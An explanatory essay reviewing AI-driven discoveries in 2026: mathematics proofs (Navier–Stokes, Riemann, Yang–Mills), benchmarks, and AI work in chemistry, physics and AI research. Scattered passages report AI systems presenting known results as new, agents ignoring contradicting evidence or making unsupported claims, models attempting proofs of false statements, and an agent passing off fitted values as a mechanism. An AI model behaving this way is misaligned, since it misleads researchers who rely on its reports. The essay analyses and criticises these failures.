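If AI systems that answer questions well can also make discoveries, they should do so first in mathematics. Mathematicians have already stated thousands of open problems precisely, so a system doesn't need the judgment to choose one. It doesn't need a laboratory either, because the proof assistant Lean can check its proofs. Failure in mathematics would have been strong evidence against AI's prospects in other sciences, but success is weaker evidence for them, because few sciences have these advantages.

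### What a checker adds

Suppose a system has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 1% and N = 300, this is about 95%. The repeated attempts only help if there is a way to identify the correct one.

About three of the 300 attempts are correct proofs, so without a checker, choosing one at random still gives a 1% chance of being right. Taking the most common answer can help when the answer is a number, but two long proofs rarely match. A fallible checker helps less than one might expect. The last column of this table assumes one that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones.

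| Chance per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 50% |
| 1% | 299 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1% |

So almost everything such a checker accepts on hard problems is wrong. The Lean kernel accepts essentially no wrong proofs, so with Lean the last column would be close to 100% in every row.

The formula overestimates success when attempts tend to fail for the same reason. If a system has a 2% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance on the other half, its average is 1%, but with 300 attempts at each problem it will solve only about half of the set.

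### From obscure Erdős problems to a famous one

In January 2026 Tony Feng and colleagues reported that a Google DeepMind system, built on its Gemini model, had tried 700 Erdős problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. The system checked its own proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean. Experts graded 200 of the proofs it had accepted and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct but interpreted the question in a way that Erdős can't have intended, often making it trivial. Of the remaining 13, five seemed to be new and eight turned out to have solutions already in the literature. OpenAI had mistaken existing solutions for new ones in October 2025. Feng's team concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

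Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark consists of 68 open problems from the same source, with results for each model and budget. The budget can matter as much as the model. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 26% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 give a 95% chance.

In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a well-known conjecture, so the problem's obscurity doesn't explain the result. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that if n points are marked on a sheet of paper, the highest possible number of pairs exactly one centimetre apart grows only slightly faster than n. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists the counterexample among the year's most notable results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls it the first time that a language model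 had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity u changes:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇P + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side gives the effects of pressure P, viscosity ν and an outside force f, such as stirring. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup.

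The Clay Mathematics Institute's official version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them can win the prize. Statement A is that flows with no outside force stay smooth forever in unlimited space, and statement B is that they do so in a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that a flow can break down in those two settings, and both allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

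On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex. The vortex spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

The outside force makes the problem easier. You can choose any motion, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over the force, so it is simple to write down a fluid whose speed becomes infinite. The hard part is that the force must stay smooth even at the moment of blowup, which requires the enormous terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity to cancel almost exactly. OpenAI's construction achieves this, but it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

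OpenAI's account of the work is unusually detailed:

1. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, with separate groups of agents trying to prove and to disprove smoothness for Navier–Stokes.
2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and found a blowup with no outside force.
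3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.
4. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start. They had exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or some 13 million per agent.
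5. GPT-6 Astra put the proof into Lean and verified it in another 17 hours.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The 17 hours may be as remarkable as the 88. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how volunteers had been slowly formalising the prime number theorem, first proved in 1896, in a few free hours at weekends.

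The agents had earlier work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked for years on constructing forced blowups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one they developed with Fan Zheng. The rumour probably helped too, since a company that believes somebody has just solved a problem has a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

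The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they had released AI-assisted proofs of their own, including one of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that they too had built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme.

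Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept drafts in Codex, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on them. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. In its announcement, OpenAI conceded that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes a firmer statement, that an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way". Outsiders can't easily test either statement because they can't inspect the training data. The two Euler results do differ, since OpenAI's has no outside force. The dispute affects how much of the achievement can be credited to the model, but not whether the theorem is true.

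OpenAI released a written proof and the Lean code. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, says people have not yet verified this proof as confidently as the later Riemann proof. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

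The institute's rules require publication in a suitable refereed outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. If the institute then wants to examine a solution in detail, it appoints a committee of at least three people. Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reports that the institute also considers whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published ideas, and may include the people behind those ideas in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could benefit from that rule. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

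### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians call the release "The Drop". In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, Terence Tao had predicted that AI would sweep through the literature within a few years and solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile.

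One manuscript proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points in the complex plane. Apart from a simple series of exceptions, these zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that those real parts are all 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is much weaker, requiring only that they all be below some fixed number less than 1.

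The zeros matter because they control how far the number of primes can stray from its usual estimate. If no real part exceeds θ, the error for primes up to x is at most about x^θ, ignoring a slowly growing factor. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰. The error in estimating that count is at most about 10¹⁰ if θ = 1/2, but could be 10¹⁸, nearly half the count, if θ = 0.9. Even so, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime.

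Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians haven't had time to read them all. A referee who spent one week on each would need almost 14 years. Every manuscript also needs a literature search.

### Yang–Mills

Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces. The theory makes extremely accurate predictions, but nobody had shown rigorously that it defines a consistent quantum theory in four-dimensional spacetime. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that it does, and also proving that the theory has a "mass gap", which means that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

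On 26 October OpenAI claimed an existence proof and gave the details to a committee of five outside experts instead of publishing them. The Nobel laureate David Gross led the committee, and the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) names the other members as Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, and they released it only later, after much controversy about the secrecy.

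For this problem, deciding whether the formal statement matches the question is much harder than it was for the Riemann hypothesis. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved the wrong kind of existence. Mathematicians usually approach such a theory by replacing continuous space with a grid of points in a finite box, then making the grid finer and the box larger. A "compactness" argument shows that the resulting sequence of theories stays within bounds, so some of its members get closer and closer to a limit. It doesn't show that there is only one limit, or what the limit is like. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … is also bounded, but it has two such limits, 0 and 1.

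The official problem statement, by Jaffe and the physicist Edward Witten, excludes existence proofs of this type unless they also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper accompanying the code acknowledges omitting the mass gap and the uniqueness of the limit as the box grows. If Woit has described the proof correctly, OpenAI has not solved half of the prize problem, though much of the coverage implied it had. OpenAI may still have proved something important. Jaffe and Witten wrote that even a construction in a finite space would be a major breakthrough, and Witten calls OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone".

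OpenAI also announced existence proofs for the theory of the strong force with quarks and for a "unified completion of the Standard Model", but these broader claims are less well supported. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the committee's assessments of this material highly incomplete. He adds that the proposed completion has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass.

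The existence proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s, which suggests that the field lacked labour more than ideas. He sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off", though he admits that he risks sounding foolish. A proof of the mass gap would therefore be better evidence of original ideas than anything AI has done with Balaban's programme. Keating's surprise in October is a reason to give little weight to anyone's guess about how long that proof will take.

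### The November proofs

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since repeated the checks and found no errors. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the earlier project that produced the formal statement. The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, though Alpöge says his method also proves the generalised version, which concerns a wider family of functions.

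The basic strategy, simplified here, comes from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 work. To show that an equation has few solutions in a finite number system, you build a polynomial that has a repeated zero, counted m times, at each of the N solutions. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so mN ≤ d. N is therefore at most d/m, and for a given d, a larger m gives a tighter bound.

You detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. In his note, which thezvi quotes, Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a substitute built from a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function for one group of symmetries into a function for another. Claude then proposed that, for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should contain √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million, with each lift imitating one repeat of a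 zero. Alpöge says that tens of suggestions impressed him as much as this one.

Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and got only a smaller result about the zeros. Alpöge brought a promising strategy and about six weeks of guidance, but he also used an unreleased version of Claude, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from him and how much from the model.

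International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge has yet to master some of the mathematics, including higher-rank automorphic forms. Alessandro Masullo had spent nearly 12 years on a separate proof without AI, and released an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages on the same day. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considers the draft credible and criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand.

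The Clay Institute was still undecided about the prize in December, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Its rules require a two-year wait, so it cannot award the prize before December 2028 unless it changes them. Alpöge has not yet published a conventional paper.

Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. This would be stronger than OpenAI's result because it would show that smooth flows can break down on their own. Nobody outside the team can fully verify the paper yet, because checking a key step requires a file of numerical data that Alpöge and Buckmaster have not released. They say it will follow.

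### Ordinary research problems

Famous problems attract huge budgets, so they are a poor guide to what a mathematician can expect from a model in everyday work. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 results from papers published at the leading conferences in theoretical computer science between 2020 and 2026. A model receives the definitions and some of the earlier results from a paper, and has to prove a later one without internet access. The team can make a task harder by leaving out intermediate results, which the model then has to discover and prove as well.

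| System | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 DeepThink | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | 68% |
| Colosseum, a Google system that combines two Gemini models | 71% |

The answers are ordinary written proofs, so Lean can't check them. A small Gemini model compares each answer with the published proof four times, and the answer passes if at least three of the verdicts are favourable. This checker agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs. If it misjudges 10% of both correct and incorrect proofs, a measured score of 68% corresponds to a true score of about 73%, and 30% to about 25%. Such errors wouldn't change the ranking. The paper calls the 100 proofs held out, but also seems to describe tuning the checker's instructions on them, so the checker could do worse on new proofs.

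Every task in TCS-Bench has a known answer, so the benchmark measures graduate-level work, even though the results were once new science. Some of the papers are several years old, and models may have seen a few of the proofs in training. Good models now do much of this work, but the best publicly available model tested still failed nearly a third of the time. Paparas and colleagues also cite an experiment in which leading models tried to prove false statements 29–70% of the time. A mathematician without a formal checker has to find these failures by reading the proofs.

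Individual mathematicians report similarly mixed experiences. Coda Story reports that Miek Messerschmidt of the University of the Witwatersrand gave Claude a problem that had stumped him, and it produced an answer within 30 minutes. He was relieved that he could stop pursuing a dead end, but also disconcerted.

### How new are the results?

All the well-known results of 2026 are new answers to questions that people had posed, the most modest degree of new science. None of them involved an AI system posing a question that mathematicians have since taken up, or creating a new framework. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs also extended strategies that people had already begun. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Head Topics that language models can carry out long, difficult arguments when the target is fixed and the criteria are written down. He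 considers choosing the right principles for quantum gravity a different task.

The Riemann proof is the most likely to contain a new method. In March Tao said mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, Alpöge's 17 million lines of code contain something of the kind. A method is valuable because people can use it on other problems, but they first have to extract it from the code. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument massively.

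Some mathematicians think this focus on theorems overlooks the purpose of mathematics. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, argues in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that the main goal of the subject is to expand human understanding. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of the work. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but have nothing to do with mountaineering.

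Others are delighted. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* quotes the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck calling his company's Navier–Stokes proof the "spectacular culmination" of a year's progress. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, who does not work for Anthropic, described Anthropic's Riemann proof as reaching the pinnacle of mathematical research. The European Mathematical Society called OpenAI's announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics, but considered it a major problem for open science that outsiders can't use the model.

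A newly proved theorem is new science whether or not anyone understands the proof. Harris and Collas have a good argument about what mathematics is for, but their concern matters more for later research. New questions and frameworks have usually come from people who understood the existing results, so a large stock of unread proofs may contribute less to them than its size suggests. AI may also help people read the proofs. Woit noted that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into written explanations.

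## The test in experimental science and AI research

In most sciences, researchers verify hypotheses with experiments, which take time and money and often give ambiguous results. Generating huge numbers of candidates is therefore much less useful than in mathematics. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year, and 1% of a model's hypotheses are true. If the laboratory picks hypotheses at random, it will find a true one about once every five years, whether the model generated a thousand or a million. If the model improves until 10% are true, the laboratory will find about two a year.

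A single experiment rarely settles a question. Suppose a test comes out positive for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. Each positive result multiplies a hypothesis's odds of being true by 0.8/0.05 = 16. A hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true rises to 14% after one positive result, 72% after two and 98% after three. One that starts at 10% reaches 97% after two, so if each round takes a month, starting with the likelier hypothesis saves about a month. This assumes that errors are independent, but a contaminated reagent can produce the same false positive every time.

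Zitnik describes the feedback from biomedical experiments as sparse, delayed and noisy. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but Zitnik thinks the evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. Medicines take even longer to test, because only trials in patients can show whether a molecule is a good medicine. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company spun out of Google DeepMind, has 17 candidate molecules under development.

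### A synthesis, an enzyme and a sketchbook

Planning can take up very little of a project's time, as it did for the method for forming carbon–carbon bonds that Google DeepMind and Molecule.one announced. Inc. Russia reports that the companies combined the Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, a platform that runs Molecule.one's robotic laboratory. The system planned 384 reactions in 30 minutes, less than a thousandth of the 31-day project. The robots then ran them, but human chemists had to work out why most of the reactions did poorly.

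The team made 52 compounds, which is good evidence that the method works on a small scale, but nobody has yet shown that it works on an industrial scale. The method combines several steps in one vessel and uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative. Thirty-nine of the compounds are absent from two commercial catalogues, but this is weaker evidence that they are new, because chemists have made many compounds that no company sells.

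Anthropic's enzyme claim is harder to assess. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said the company had used Claude to discover a potential successor to CRISPR. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the same enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Biologists can test what the enzymes do, but no laboratory test can show who understood them first or whether Claude drew on the group's work. If the group is right, Anthropic presented existing knowledge as new, as OpenAI did in its October 2025 announcement about the Erdős problems. Calling the system a successor to CRISPR is also a forecast of its usefulness, which biologists may need years to check.

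Historians can instead check a model's answer against archives. Mark Humphries of Wilfrid Laurier University asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an unsigned album of Canadian scenes from 1808. In 22 minutes it named a French aristocrat, the Vicomte de Chabot, after finding a footnote in a 2014 dissertation that pointed to little-known papers. Humphries ordered the papers and found a diary entry for 18 June 1808 in which Chabot described making one of the drawings. IO+ adds that Claude Fable 5.2 also named Chabot but did not find the diary. The discovery is modest, but it is better confirmed than the enzyme claim because the model's answer led Humphries to evidence the model had not seen.

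### Do agents change their minds?

Experiments are useful only if the researcher responds to the results. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study by N. M. Anoop Krishnan of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, Kevin Jablonka of Friedrich Schiller University Jena and their colleagues. They gave AI agents chemistry problems, such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution. The agents could request experiments, some simulated and others run on real equipment, including an atomic force microscope.

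Most benchmarks score only the final answer. Krishnan and Jablonka's team instead annotated each step of 619 tasks:

- In 68% of the tasks, the agent ignored evidence at least once.
- In 53%, it made a claim without any supporting evidence.
- When evidence contradicted an agent's view, it successfully changed its output only 26% of the time.

Krishnan says an agent may keep its hypothesis or plan even when the evidence against it is clear. This does little harm in mathematics, since the Lean kernel will reject the bad proof. In a laboratory, an agent that ignores a negative result may spend the next month testing the same false idea.

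These numbers probably make current systems look worse than they are. The team tested three language models in two kinds of agent, one of which prompted the model to explain its approach before and after using tools. None was a reasoning model, the type trained to work through problems step by step. Human chemists also cling to favourite hypotheses, so the 26% would be easier to interpret with a human score for comparison.

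Reasoning models may be better at this, but their written steps don't prove it. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and others have found that models can write correct steps and then give a wrong answer, and that models trained on nonsensical steps can still give right answers. It is therefore safer to judge an agent by the experiments it runs and whether its conclusions change afterwards.

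### Predicting and explaining

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents, including reasoning models, on longer projects. Its 26 tasks, written with ten scientists, cover neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry. Each starts from a puzzling observation that human scientists have partly explained. For example, different models of turbulence predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor, and the agent has to find out why.

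The agents ran their experiments on computers, mostly in simulators, so they got results much faster than they would have in a laboratory. For each task, an agent had one powerful graphics processor, four hours and up to 1,000 iterations. It could search the web, but not for the research behind the task. At the end, it submitted a written explanation, a program that made predictions and a log of its experiments.

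Geng and colleagues scored three things. The explanation first had to respect basic facts of the field. The program had to predict data the agent had not seen, and the explanation also had to support answers to yes-or-no questions about scientific insights (306 in total). Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the explanations and could run further experiments to check them. The human scores are for scientists' existing solutions.

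| System | Predictive accuracy | Insights supported | Tasks where the explanation broke a basic constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47% | 42% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 29% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 43% | 36% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 25% | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 49% | 70% | 0 of 26 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the human solutions but explained much less. On average, none of the seven agents tested surpassed human scientists in predictive accuracy, although the paper's abstract describes agents as doing so.

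On a combined score, which is zero for any task where the explanation breaks a basic constraint, Fable 5.1 got 30% and the humans got 64%. Without the penalty, Fable 5.1 would have scored roughly 44%, so broken constraints explain about 14 points of the 34-point gap. Missing insights explain nearly all the rest.

The comparison favours the human scientists in two ways. The questions are based partly on what the scientists had already found, so an agent that discovered something else would get no credit for it. The scientists also had far longer than four hours. But the models' training data may have included the original research, and the AI judges seem to have been generous. A fusion expert who read several submissions on one reactor thought Fable 5.1's was the best, but judged it closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. The gap in insights, 42% against 70%, is large enough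 that it probably reflects a real weakness, though the figures don't measure that weakness precisely.

### Two results in theoretical physics

In some areas of theoretical physics, checking a result is closer to checking a proof in mathematics. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how the physicist Andrew Strominger took a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, to OpenAI early that year. Strominger and his collaborators had failed to solve it but understood it well enough to state it clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a stronger internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. Four physicists then spent a week working through the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing a paper. Alex Lupsasca, one of the four, called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Lupsasca works for OpenAI,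 but Strominger, who doesn't, was also impressed.

Quantum gravity has no such verifier. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, and physicists have struggled for decades to combine it with quantum mechanics. The usual approach treats gravity as small ripples on a fixed background, and at high precision its calculations give infinite answers. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts instead from a causal diamond, the region of spacetime that light signals can pass through on the way from one event to a later one. He solves the equations that constrain gravity on the region's boundary, then turns the remaining variables into quantum ones.

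As a check, he calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, and gets a finite answer where the usual expansion gives an infinite one. He also derives the standard formula relating a black hole's entropy to the area of its horizon, and a known correction to that formula. In the low-energy limit, he recovers Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections.

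The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim gave the most detailed criticism. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, accepts that the classical part of the work looks sound. But there are many ways to solve the constraints before moving to quantum variables, and he thinks the resulting theory will almost certainly depend on the choice. He proposes three quick checks for any such theory, and argues that this one does not pass them:

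- **Entropy:** The theory should give a black hole's entropy by counting its microscopic states. Chandrasekaran uses an older argument, which requires a region to have a finite number of independent states. Oppenheim says the proof of this assumes its own conclusion.
- **Symmetry:** The physics should not depend on the choice of coordinates. Chandrasekaran makes this an axiom, without showing that any theory satisfies all his axioms.
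- **Classical limit:** The theory should reduce to general relativity. The argument for this needs an operator that governs change over time, which the paper never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach and check the preprint against them. They found 21 obstacles, and by their count the preprint solves a minor one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim admits that he hasn't checked every detail, and Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that he defends a rival theory. His three checks are more persuasive than the count because other physicists can confirm or reject them by reading the paper.

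Other reactions were mixed. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* quotes the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer, who says the preprint contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with published ideas. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more favourable, pointing out that the work in the paper would once have taken years.

Even a consistent theory might not describe the universe. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) compares two successes of general relativity. Einstein's equations gave the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, with nothing adjusted to fit, but astronomers already knew the number. The theory also predicted how far starlight bends near the Sun, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919. Chandrasekaran's entropy formula is like the Mercury result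 because the right answer was already known, and a physicist who knows the answer can discard any approach that doesn't produce it. Xataka points out that the preprint describes only space without matter and offers nothing anyone can measure yet.

Physicists already have string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment to choose between them. An AI that wrote a hundred more candidate theories would do little to settle the question unless one of them made a testable prediction.

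Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that Chandrasekaran works for OpenAI, which supplied the computing power, although the preprint lists only his Stanford affiliation. In October, he used another project to illustrate his methods and said that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while agents carry out calculations, explore alternatives and revise arguments. If he divided the quantum gravity work the same way, the preprint is evidence about what AI can do with a physicist's assumptions, and Oppenheim objects partly to those assumptions.

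### AI systems doing AI research

AI research is an intermediate case. An experiment is often a program that runs in minutes or hours, so agents can test far more ideas than a chemist can. Deciding whether an idea is worth publishing still takes judgement.

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University compared an AI model's ideas for research on language models with those of human experts. More than 100 researchers took part, some writing ideas and others reviewing them without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them. On average, reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.8. Of about 4,000 ideas the AI wrote on a topic, only around 200 were distinct.

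In a 2025 follow-up, Si's team recruited 43 researchers to test the ideas. Each was randomly assigned one idea, from either the AI or the experts, and spent over 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. New reviewers scored the papers blind. Ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and on many measures the experts moved ahead. The ideas came from a 2024 model and 43 projects is a small sample, so the result may not hold for current systems. But it is a good reason to distrust any study that rates ideas only on paper, since an idea's flaws may become visible only when someone tries it.

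In the same year as Si's first study, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, which was meant to handle a whole project, from the idea to the finished paper. In an independent evaluation, 42% of that version's experiments failed because of coding errors. A later version did better. Sakana submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, and one scored above the average threshold for acceptance. According to Hindustan Times, more than two-thirds of human-written papers passed the same threshold. The successful paper reported that a training technique had not worked as hoped. Sakana published an account in Nature in March 2026. The system could produce an acceptable minor paper, at least sometimes, but that is some way from an important result.

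*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) directly measured performance against published research. AI agents turned 1,000 recent AI papers into tasks that no human checked. The agents reproduced each paper's method, usually in a smaller experiment, and the method's score became the score to beat. One task is to train a transformer, a type of neural network, without the normalisation layers that usually keep training stable. The AI models being tested must raise the transformer's accuracy on a small set of photographs without changing its size or data.

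The models beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts when they started with its code, and in 74% when they had only the problem. The abstract's claim that the models surpass human researchers 74% of the time is too strong. Lu and colleagues ran the comparison on only ten of the 1,000 tasks, chosen because they needed little computing power. The human researchers had designed their methods for the original experiments and had no chance to adapt them to the smaller ones. The models could also check their scores on part of the test data any number of times, although the final score included hidden data too.

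A training experiment by the same team suggests that the papers' methods were fairly easy to beat. The team had a small model, Qwen3-8B, propose ideas for ten other papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried them out. A score of 0 matches the paper's method, and 100 is roughly typical of leading models. Qwen3-8B's median idea scored 41 before training on records of earlier attempts, already comfortably better than the human method, and 106 afterward. Qwen3-8B is a very weak model by 2026 standards, so beating these papers probably doesn't take an exceptional idea. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have contributed some of the gain, despite instructions to follow each idea exactly.

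Kirgis and colleagues used a more demanding test in July 2026, with the original researchers as judges. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, another leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and researchers may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. But they know the questions better than anyone, and Lu's tasks involve no such judgement, because only a higher score counts.

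### Which step fails most often

Execution was an obvious weakness of the 2024 systems, but it is no longer the main weakness of AI systems, at least for work on a computer. Ideas are harder to assess. Si's follow-up found that AI ideas had looked better than they were, but Lu's results suggest that current models have plenty of adequate ideas when success is measured by a number.

In these studies, agents fail most often at interpretation, which includes deciding what a result means and what to test next. Scientists who read the EurekaBench logs found agents treating a good fit as an explanation. In one neuroscience task, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until it got the target response, then presented the adjusted values as the mechanism. In a fusion task, Claude Fable 5.1 identified an effect as a possible artefact of the simulation but did not run the simple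 check that would have settled the question. Agents also stopped early, averaging between 55 and 206 calls per task against a limit of 1,000 iterations, though the four-hour limit may have cut some runs short.

Another of Geng and colleagues' tests separates what an agent understood from what its work contained. Judges found support for 23% of the insights when they had only Fable 5.1's own submission, and for 42% when they could run further experiments on its explanations. The agent had therefore already built the mechanism needed to reach about another fifth of the insights, but had not drawn those insights from it.

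Judgement of worth may be just as weak, but few studies measure it, because people usually choose the question beforehand. In EurekaBench, Geng and colleagues showed Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two tasks, and the contribution of insights to its combined score rose by 33 and 16 percentage points. Telling it only that a good explanation should be useful for future research added 10 and 8 points. This suggests that some of what looks like poor interpretation is a failure to recognise what is worth explaining. A scientist can make up for this by supplying the questions if they are already known.

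## Why usefulness might jump at a threshold

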